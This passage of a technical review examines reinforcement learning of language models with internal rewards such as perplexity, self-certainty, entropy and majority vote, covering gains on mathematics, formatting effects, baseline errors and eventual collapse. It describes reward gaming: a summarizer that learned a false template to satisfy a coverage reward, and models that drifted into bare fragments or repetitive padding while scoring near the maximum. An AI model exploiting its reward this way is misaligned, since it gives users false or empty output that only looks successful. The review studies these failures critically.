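$$r_{\text{SA}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)$$

The method also limits the value to between −1 and 1. The logarithm on the right is the MMI score at $\lambda = 1$, so self-aligned reward increases with mutual information per token. If the question lowers a response's perplexity from 3 to 1.5, the reward is 0.5. For ten-token replies in the book example, the reward is about 0.21 for the stock sentence and 0.41 for a recommendation. The only extra computation is one more pass over each response without the question.

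Han and colleagues broke the reward down by token for a word problem about Janet and her ducks. "Janet", "duck" and "16" scored highly where the response first took them from the question. A second "Janet" scored low because the model could predict it from the response itself. A response takes less new information from the question as it goes on, which lowers its average score and favors short responses.

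Self-aligned reward can separate responses that an answer checker scores the same. Han and colleagues compared several kinds of response to 200 mathematics questions, using the sum of the verified reward and self-aligned reward. Partly correct responses with a wrong final answer had an average advantage of −0.01, while completely wrong or irrelevant ones had −1.44. The verified reward is zero for both, so the difference comes entirely from self-aligned reward. Concise and redundant correct responses differed much less, with average advantages of 1.15 and 1.00.

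In the main experiments, Han and colleagues added 0.2 times the self-aligned reward to the verified reward. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.0% | 765 |
| Verified reward | 69.1% | 1,031 |
| Verified reward + mean log-probability | 69.9% | 936 |
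| Verified reward + self-aligned reward | 71.4% | 894 |
| Self-aligned reward alone | 21.0% | 84 |

When combined with a verified reward, subtracting the perplexity computed without the question works slightly better than rewarding low perplexity directly. Across the four models tested, self-aligned reward added 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points to GRPO's average accuracy and shortened responses by 13% to 45%. The paper claims improvements over GRPO of at least 4% in accuracy and 30% in length, but in its table no model gained that much accuracy and only one shortened its responses that much.

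Without the verified reward, accuracy falls to less than half its starting value and responses shrink to about a ninth of their original length. Han and colleagues describe the result as shallow reasoning. The formula helps explain this, because a response that takes a few facts from the question and stops gets a high average. Copying the question would also score very well, as it did in the DialoGPT experiment. The verified reward discourages both strategies when they produce wrong answers, but no such check exists for a request to recommend a novel.

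### Averages that never penalize copying

Rewarding mutual information can make each reply more specific to its prompt, but it doesn't ensure that replies differ from one another. If one of the 40 book recommendations scores slightly better than the others, training can make the model give that same specific, relevant answer to everyone who asks.

*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that a generator needs only two different outputs to achieve any optimal trade-off between two average scores. This holds for any two scores that a program computes for each output separately and then averages over outputs, such as log-perplexity and the variety of words in a text.

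In the proof, each possible output is a point whose coordinates are its two scores. If a generator chooses randomly among outputs, its average scores lie in the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of that shape, where each corner is a single output and each point on a straight segment between corners is a mixture of the two outputs at its ends.

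For example, suppose developers want the lowest average log-perplexity, subject to an average word-variety score of at least 5.0. Document A has a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a variety score of 4.8, and document B has 3.0 and 5.4. If A and B are neighboring corners of the shape, the best generator writes A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time, which gives an average variety score of 5.0 and an average log-perplexity of 2.33. A thousand samples from this generator would meet the target but contain only two distinct documents. Without the variety requirement, one document would be enough. Computing perplexity with a better model wouldn't change this, because the program would still never compare outputs with each other.

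The theorem assumes that each output's score is fixed, but an internal reward changes with the policy. With a log-probability reward, this makes the pressure against variety even stronger. If 40 books are equally good recommendations, a model that always recommends the same one gets the same average human rating as a model that recommends all 40 with equal probability, but its expected log-probability is 0 instead of −3.69.

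Average human ratings therefore share part of this weakness. A rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell that a thousand other people received the same one, and typicality bias, the preference for familiar wording, might even raise the rating of the most common reply. Raters can report the sameness only if they see several replies together.

### Varied words and varied texts

The word-variety score in these experiments is the entropy of the word frequencies within a text. It is zero for "red red red red" and 1.39 nats for four different words. It differs from the token entropy of earlier sections, which describes the model's predictions. It also does not measure diversity across texts, since a model that writes the same essay every time can still score high if the essay's vocabulary is varied.

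To measure diversity across texts, Amin and colleagues had a language model judge groups of eight outputs from the same generator. The judge scored each output's quality and sorted the usable ones by content, counting outputs that differed only in the names filled into a template as the same. Eight outputs with the same content get a diversity score of 0, an even split between two kinds gets 3.3, and eight different kinds get 10.

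The models were small diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at a time. DiDi-Instruct, a model distilled to need fewer steps, had 1.5 to 4.7 times lower perplexity than the older model MDLM in all eight comparisons. But the judge rated MDLM higher on quality in seven comparisons and tied the two models in the other. It also rated MDLM higher on diversity in all eight, with scores of 6.6 for MDLM and 2.0 for DiDi-Instruct in one comparison. According to the paper, DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible text, which can lower perplexity while keeping word entropy high.

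However, diversity across texts can rise as perplexity falls. When Amin and colleagues made MDLM's sampling favor more likely tokens, its perplexity at 16 steps fell from 358 to 102 and its word entropy fell from 5.79 to 5.35, but judged quality rose from 3.85 to 4.36 and diversity across texts rose from 6.00 to 7.57. One reason is that the share of unusable outputs fell from 13.3% to 6.6%. Human ratings of GPT-2's text also improved as the most improbable text disappeared.

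These experiments changed how models generate text but didn't train any model to lower its perplexity. The main results also rely on scores from language-model judges, which the paper acknowledges need fuller validation by people.

### Conversations and summaries that people judged

Two older experiments trained models with likelihood rewards on open-ended text and had people assess the results. Both used a frozen model to compute the likelihood, and both used other rewards alongside it.

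In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Half the weight in the reward went to the mean log-probability of a reply plus the mean log-probability of the preceding message given that reply. The other half discouraged the chatbot from repeating its own previous turn and from writing messages that the frozen model would be likely to answer with one of eight stock phrases. The comparison system used mutual information to rerank its replies.

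Crowdworkers preferred the trained chatbot's single replies in 40% of cases and the other system's in 36%. For five-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 12%. Both systems used mutual information, so the gain probably comes largely from the added penalties and from training on whole conversations, and is weak evidence about likelihood as a reward. The trained chatbot still sometimes got stuck in loops where its two copies repeatedly asked each other's name and age. The researchers concluded that hand-written rewards couldn't cover everything that makes a good conversation and that rewards from people would be better.

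*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to summarize news articles without example summaries. A fluency reward, based on the summary's log-probability under a language model trained on news, has a weight of 1. A coverage reward, which measures how well another model can use the summary to fill in keywords missing from the article, has a weight of 5. *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022) similarly combines a perplexity reward with rewards for similarity to the source and for length.

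During development, one version of the Summary Loop learned to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z". It filled the three slots with names and keywords from the article, which earned some coverage but often made the summary false. The template is a stock reply with just enough added from each article to satisfy the coverage reward.

Laban and colleagues stopped it with a rule that compared each new summary with the last 100 and deducted 2 points if any word appeared at the same position in more than half of them. In the final models, only 2.5% of summaries triggered this rule. Other rules penalized repeated three-word phrases and unfinished sentences.

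The paper's first author then checked summaries for errors without knowing which system had written them. There were 200 from the paper's own system and 200 from each of two systems that had learned from human-written summaries.

| System | Fluency score | Ungrammatical | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 0.508 | 7% | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% | 31% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% | 24% |

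The Summary Loop's fluency score was higher even than that of human-written summaries, at 0.612, yet it made the most grammatical errors of the three systems. This is partly because it rewrote more. The passages it copied averaged 8 words, compared with 25 for Pointer-Generator, and copied sentences are usually grammatical. Laban and colleagues also point out that a language model rewards likely word sequences, which are not necessarily grammatical. The evidence is limited, with one annotator and three systems, but grammaticality is the quality a likelihood reward should capture most easily.

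None of these experiments used a model's own perplexity as the only reward and then had people rate its open-ended writing. The models were also much weaker than today's. A stronger model might write better stock replies and more convincing templates, but it would still have to divide its probability among 40 good books.

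## What confidence rewards gain on mathematics, and where the gain comes from

Confidence is a better guide to quality in mathematics than in open-ended writing. Most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so a model that can solve a problem doesn't have to divide its probability among many good replies. In 2025, several groups reported that training on confidence alone raised mathematics scores about as much as training on checked answers. Closer study suggests that much of this improvement came from models ending their responses properly and putting the answer where the grading program could read it.

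### Scores close to those from checked answers

Zhao and colleagues trained base models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They compared a verified reward with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty and needs no reference answers. For the smallest model below, they also tried rewarding the most common answer among the rollouts.

The table gives scores in percent. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems outside the training set. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a given program's output. AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate on general instructions, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

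| Model size | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| 3 billion | Verified | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 billion | Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 billion | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 7.1 |
| 7 billion | No training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
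| 7 billion | Verified | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 | 8.5 |
| 7 billion | Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 12.8 |
| 14 billion | No training | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 | 8.5 |
| 14 billion | Verified | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 | 17.5 |
| 14 billion | Self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 | 20.6 |

On the mathematics tests, self-certainty came within 3.4 points of the verified reward for the smallest model and matched or slightly beat it for the other two.

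Agarwal and colleagues found similar results when they used EM-RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, on 35,000 mathematics problems. Rewarding low token entropy raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%, and rewarding the summed log-probability raised it to 41.6%. With verified rewards, the same model reached 42.1% using GRPO and 43.9% using RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others.

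EM-FT, which lowers the entropy directly, reached 40.2% with one response per problem and about a thirteenth of the computation. On two programming tests, with a different starting model, the token-entropy reward raised the average from 22.3% to 27.0%, but EM-FT raised it only to 22.8%.

Agarwal and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning runs early based on validation results. If those results were accuracy scores, the method still depended on some checked answers.

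### Gains outside mathematics

Intuitor's programming results are more surprising, because the training problems contained no programming. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the verified reward lowered it slightly. Intuitor's gain depended on the KL penalty. The score was 15.3% with a coefficient of 0.005, 9.0% with 0.0001, and 8.1% with no penalty. In the larger models, the two rewards gave almost the same LiveCodeBench scores.

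Some of the gain seems to have come from the model attempting the task at all. Zhao and colleagues followed one programming problem through training. Before training and at steps 10 and 20, the model returned only the unfilled template from the prompt, a comment reading "YOUR CODE HERE". It wrote an incorrect program at step 30 and a correct one at step 40. On another problem, a model trained with the verified reward also returned the empty template.

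AlpacaEval comes closest of these tests to measuring usefulness to people, and Intuitor scored higher on it than the verified reward at all three sizes. But the judge was a language model, which may give predictable text higher scores. The result also varied with the starting model and the training data. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model from Meta, the verified reward produced a higher win rate than Intuitor, 13.6% against 12.4%. When Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems instead of mathematics, its win rate rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%.

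### Confidence in the final answer

RENT rewards low token entropy averaged over the whole response, but *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that confidence correlated most with accuracy in the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and correlated little near the beginning. This makes sense because a model generates its answer with all of its reasoning as context, so a contradiction or an unresolved step can make it less certain of the answer.

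An average over the whole response gives the answer little weight. In a 500-token response with a 10-token answer, 98% of the weight is on other tokens.

RENT still improved scores for six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MATH500 accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3%. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems, rose from 11.0% to 27.0%.

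These gains were measured on the training questions. RENT needs no answers, so the researchers could train a model on a test's questions and then grade it on the same ones. This is legitimate for solving a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones. GSM8K was the only test with separate training questions. On it, one model gained 11.1 points and the other five gained between 0.2 and 1.1, although some of them had little room to improve.

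### Right answers in the wrong format

A grading program usually accepts an answer only in a specified place, such as inside a LaTeX box, so a model can solve a problem and still get no credit. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and sorted its answers to MATH500 by correctness and format.

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer | Wrong format in total |
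|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 | 2 |

By step 20, the number of answers that earned credit had risen by 28. The number of correct answers in any format fell from 291 to 289 over the same period, so the entire gain came from formatting.

By step 40, the number of answers that earned credit was back where it started. Before training, another 31 right answers had failed only on format, but at step 40 none did. The paper gives the totals for this step as 235 right and 261 wrong, and describes a fall in right answers from 291 to 235. The two totals for step 40 appear to be swapped, because the separate counts add up to 261 right answers and the reported accuracy of 52.6% matches 261 out of 496.

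Format can also explain some odd starting scores in Zhao and colleagues' results. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and on both programming tests. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the larger model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, which could easily have lowered its score. Qwen3-14B, a newer and still larger model, scored only 48.0% on GSM8K before training and 86.4% after training with Intuitor. The model is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic from a reward that contains no answers.

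But format doesn't explain the whole gain. The RENT paper reports a control in which the reward was 1 for any response in the required format, whether or not the answer was correct, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over six models and five tests, this format reward raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, about half of the 5.7 points gained with RENT. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons.

The evidence for that second half is weaker on new questions. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward by 9.9 points for the Mistral model. For the other five models, the two rewards scored within 1 point of each other, and the format reward scored higher for three of them.

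### Why the gains fade

Zhang and colleagues compared self-certainty, negative token entropy and mean log-probability as rewards. They report that, overall, performance improved for about 20 steps and then declined. The table shows MATH500 accuracy in percent for five of their runs.

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
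| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

The timing varies by model. Qwen2.5-3B follows the summary, but Qwen3-4B was still improving at step 60 with the token-entropy reward, and the model with extra mathematical pretraining was still improving at step 80. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this last model's knowledge of mathematics let it reason well with less deliberation.

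A run can also improve on one test while getting worse on another. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 steps. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20, then fell to 30.8% at step 80. These percentages imply 26 graded problems, with 13, 16 and 8 correct answers respectively.

The length limits probably explain part of this difference. Zhang and colleagues cut off responses at 3,072 tokens on MATH500 but at 20,480 on the AIME. Qwen3 models often reason at length, so shortening their responses can raise the MATH500 score by letting more of them finish. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct product of eight sines, kept checking it by other methods, and reached the limit without giving a final answer. On the AIME, where the limit is higher and the problems are harder, losing the extra checks does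 more harm than good.

In another of their examples, training with the token-entropy reward first helped the model and then led it to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$, which is $-13x + 3$. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B found the remainder but kept discussing how to write it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it set up the problem correctly but added up the coefficients of $x$ wrongly, getting −5 instead of −13, and answered $-5x + 3$ without checking.

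Zhang and colleagues measured this change by counting 14 words that often mark a new assumption or a second look, including "wait", "but", "however", "maybe" and "check". Models tend to be uncertain at such words, so a confidence reward discourages them. With the self-certainty reward, the words' frequency in MATH500 responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers conclude that training first corrects underconfidence, in which the model keeps reconsidering a correct answer, and then causes overconfidence, in which it accepts a wrong one.

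The word counts only partly support this conclusion. For Qwen2.5-3B, the words' frequency fell mostly in the first 20 steps, while the model's score was rising. For Qwen3-4B, the frequency was 0.044 at both step 20 and step 80, but accuracy fell by 4.9 points in between. The researchers didn't test whether restoring the words would restore the accuracy, so something else could have caused both changes.

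Zhao and colleagues' scores also show signs of an early peak. After 10 steps, Intuitor had brought Qwen2.5-3B to 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% for the verified reward. They present this lead as faster learning. By the end of training, Intuitor's scores had slipped slightly to 79.2% and 61.2%, while the verified reward had reached 82.6% and 63.6%.

The two teams disagree about how severe the decline is. Zhao and colleagues' run ended after 58 steps with a MATH500 score of 61.2%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 49.6% at step 60 with the same model, reward and training problems. The teams used different training software and slightly different group sizes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Intuitor can be more sensitive to training settings than a verified reward, and report that too high a learning rate made a 7-billion-parameter model worse after a brief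 improvement.

### Which models and tasks benefit

Zhang and colleagues found that base models improved but instruction-tuned models mostly got worse. They suspected that the difference lay in how uncertain a model was at the start, and tested this by blending the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

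The blend is the base model at $r = 0$ and the instruction-tuned model at $r = 1$. Each blend was then trained with self-certainty as the reward.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights, $r$ | Average token entropy before training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear improvement |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear improvement |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear improvement |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear improvement |
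| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or none |

The results fit the idea that a confidence reward helps only when the model has some uncertainty to remove. But blending in instruction-tuned weights probably also makes the model better at following the required format. The low-entropy blends may have gained little because they had few formatting errors left to correct. The experiment can't separate these explanations because entropy and instruction-following change together.

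Initial entropy doesn't predict every result either. RENT improved instruction-tuned models, but mostly on the questions they were trained on. Intuitor raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model's MATH accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6%, while training with the verified reward raised it to 49.4%.

The gain also depends on what the model already knows. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters. The verified reward raised its average over five tests from 19.6% to 25.6%, but the two EM-RL rewards reached only 19.9% and 20.5%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the Llama model lacked some of the reasoning habits of the Qwen models, which made its confidence less reliable. Zhao and colleagues could not raise the near-zero accuracy of a Llama 3.2 base model with Intuitor, probably because the model didn't know the chat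 format.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a task about people's values, in which the model was given several statements about a person and had to predict whether that person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 65.9% accurate, and every version of entropy minimization left it between 66.0% and 66.3%. The researchers attribute the small gain to broad assumptions about values from pretraining, which can make the model confident even when they don't fit the individual. This is a narrow test with one model, but it bears more directly than mathematics on whether confidence can stand in for what people want.

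### Random rewards

If confidence rewards mostly bring out what a model can already do, other rewards that contain no information about the answer might do the same. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that even random rewards improved some Qwen models on mathematics.

The RENT paper tested this by giving each response a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. With this random reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five tests rose from 50.2% to 52.8%. The average reached 57.7% with RENT, 55.9% with majority voting and 55.5% with Intuitor. RENT's lead over voting came entirely from the AIME. The random reward's scores were within 0.4 points of the format reward's on every test, which suggests that both mainly corrected the format of the answers. A random reward therefore can't explain most of the gain from confidence, at least on questions the model trained on.

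In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a random reward severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B. They take this as evidence that Intuitor's gains are real. The result rules out the possibility that any reward would have worked in their setting, but it doesn't show whether the gains came from better reasoning or better formatting.

A random reward can help even though it favors right and wrong responses equally. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* proposes that updates from correct responses add up while those from incorrect responses tend to cancel out. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a different cause in the training method. They built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. A standard policy-gradient method behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever action the model had favored at the start. A random reward under GRPO can therefore act like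 a weak confidence reward, which makes it a poor neutral baseline for judging confidence rewards.

Other results also suggest these models need very little information to improve. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) cites a finding that reinforcement learning on a single problem with a checked answer can match training on thousands. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of the ability must already be in the model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups such findings with claims that rewards needn't be very accurate, and links the field's conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task.

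### Contamination and understated baselines

The models may have memorized some of the test answers during pretraining. If a test question and its solution were in the pretraining data, a model may assign high probability to that answer, and a confidence reward would make it give the answer more reliably. Confidence and accuracy would then rise together, as they would if the model had become better at reasoning.

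To address this concern, Zhao and colleagues also trained OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Intuitor raised its MATH accuracy from 30.2% to 37.2%, and the verified reward raised it to 37.4%, so the gain is not limited to models with undisclosed training data. Public data lets others search for the test questions, but doesn't by itself show that they are absent. The 2025 AIME is another check, because Zhang and colleagues say none of their models saw it in pretraining. But with 26 graded problems, a gain of three correct answers is weak evidence, and the later losses were larger.

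A simpler objection is that the models were better before training than the papers reported. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three papers on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those that Alibaba or standardized evaluations had published for the same models. Some trained models scored lower than the correctly measured starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the same improvement would have been possible without changing any parameters. They recommend using the correct prompt format and sampling temperature, extracting answers more carefully, and including a few worked examples in the prompt.

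The papers above also report different starting scores for similar models. Agarwal and colleagues give a starting score of 43.8% on MATH500 for a 7-billion-parameter model. They call it Qwen2.5-Math-7B when describing the training, but Zhang and colleagues measured 53.2% for the version of that model with only 1.5 billion parameters. In the results table, Agarwal and colleagues instead call it Qwen2.5-7B, for which Zhao and colleagues measured 63.6%. EM-RL raised the score to 67.2% or 70.8%, depending on the reward. If the model had started at 63.6%, the gain would be 4 to 7 points instead of 23 to 27.

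The RENT paper has a related inconsistency. Its text says the mathematical Qwen models start at or near zero because they follow instructions poorly, and describes their gains as quite large. But its table lists starting scores of 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH500 for the same models, with gains of 6.6 and 4.8 percentage points. The text may describe earlier measurements.

An understated baseline inflates the apparent gain from both verified and confidence rewards, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the two reached similar scores. But it makes that finding less impressive. If a better prompt could produce most of the gain, the scores may be similar because both rewards taught the model to finish its answer and put it in a box.

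## Why training on confidence ends in collapse, and attempts to prevent it

Most of the confidence-reward runs described so far were short, and some were already getting worse within 80 steps. Longer training usually ends in collapse, in which the internal reward keeps rising while accuracy falls sharply, sometimes to zero. He and colleagues present a theorem about why these rewards make a model increasingly certain, and many training runs that show when accuracy falls. The theorem explains the growing certainty well, but it is less good at explaining the fall in accuracy, which seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on at once.

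### From a 40% majority to near certainty

The theorem concerns the majority-vote reward. Suppose each update finds the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$. This objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

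where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. This policy multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

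$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

Each update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting share of 40%, the odds go from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, so the share rises to about 64%, 83% and 93%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If a different answer, starting at 30%, were correct, its share would fall to about 3.5% after three updates.

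He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 100% if the same answer wins every vote and each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to $\pi^*$. According to their theorem, each update multiplies the remaining probability, $1-p$, by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. But the proof supports that rate only if every update reaches its optimum and $p is already close to 1$. If each update covered a tenth of the distance, the policy would still converge to the same place, but the factor would eventually be about 0.94, which is much slower.

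A check on four MATH problems, with 1,024 rollouts each, agreed with the theorem. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the probability, rose to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, and never lost its lead. The first assumption is less likely to hold in the main experiments, which use eight rollouts. An answer with a 7% probability would be missing from more than half of the groups of eight, so another answer would often win the vote.

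In the limit, the policy always gives the majority answer but keeps the relative probabilities of the different responses that reach it. A likelihood reward preserves less variety. For the summed log-probability, the same derivation gives $\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k^{1+1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ each update squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the earlier example of a model that recommends novels, two such updates would raise the probability of the stock sentence from 20% to 99.6%.

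The penalty in this derivation anchors each update to the policy from the previous step, so the anchor moves with the policy. A penalty toward the original model with $\beta = 1$ would instead hold the majority answer in the example at 64% however long training lasted. But $\beta$ is usually far smaller. At 0.005, the value in the experiments below that include a penalty, the multiplier is $e^{200}$ and the limit is practically 100%. The default runs had no KL penalty, so $\beta$ has no counterpart in them, and their speed depended on the learning rate and clipping. The theorem is an idealization that gives the direction of training but not its speed.

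### Five rewards and four settings

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the majority-vote reward matched or beat a verified reward on three sets of competition problems. Later, the rollouts continued to agree more, but the majority answers matched the answer key less often and accuracy on the competition problems fell.

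To test whether better settings would prevent this, they varied four settings for each of five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, mean log-probability and whole-sequence probability. The table gives the results for majority vote.

| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; at 1.2, stable for longer than at 1.0 but with a lower peak |
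| Problems per parameter update | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and within 220 at 16; stable for the whole run at 4 and 8 |
| KL penalty | None or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |

Nearly every combination of settings eventually got worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. The update size matters because the policy generates rollouts for 64 problems at a time. If training then splits them into 64 updates, the later updates rely on votes from an earlier version of the policy.

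Surprisingly, using more rollouts makes the policy become certain sooner. A larger vote should identify the model's preferred answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer more consistently.

Self-certainty was the only reward that didn't lead to collapse in the runs shown, which covered one pass through the data, but it didn't improve accuracy much either. He et al. nevertheless describe the rise and fall as universal, which goes further than their results for this reward. Other experiments suggest that self-certainty can also lead to collapse. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang et al. (2026) report Intuitor runs with both Qwen3-1.7B and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model in which self-certainty increased while validation accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

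### Short answers, padding and slow decline

Using whole-sequence probability as the reward led to the very short responses described earlier, and using token entropy or mean log-probability led to repetitive padding. Models trained on the majority vote or self-certainty also declined, but more slowly.

He et al. suggest that replacing the product with the average log-probability would probably reduce the bias toward short responses. But that average is the mean log-probability reward, which led to padding in their own experiments.

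Both failures would be obvious to a reader who asked for an explanation and got a bare fragment or a page of repetition, yet the reward would be close to its maximum. An automatic check on length or repeated phrases could catch these responses, but not a fluent response that is confidently wrong.

### Training on one problem at a time

Average accuracy can hide what happens to individual problems, so He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems from MATH500. Each copy made 100 passes over its problem, with mean log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether each copy's answer under greedy decoding was correct.

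Of the 25 answers, two became correct and one became incorrect. On the other 22 problems, the model grew more confident in the answer it already preferred. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first but the most confident rollout was usually right, so training gradually moved the model toward the right answer.

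Sharpening a model on one problem can also change its answers to others. In a further test, six copies of the model each trained on a problem where the most confident rollout was mostly wrong, yet two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The researchers already knew that more confidence would help on these two problems, because both had become correct in the first experiment. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often sharpening on one problem helps on others.

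### Small training sets

The number of training problems mattered more than most of the settings. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps, with the majority-vote reward. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

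Too much practice on individual problems can't be the cause. Each step used 32 problems, so every problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Yet the policy moved less when the set was small. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behavior only on those problems, while training on a large one changes its behavior as a whole.

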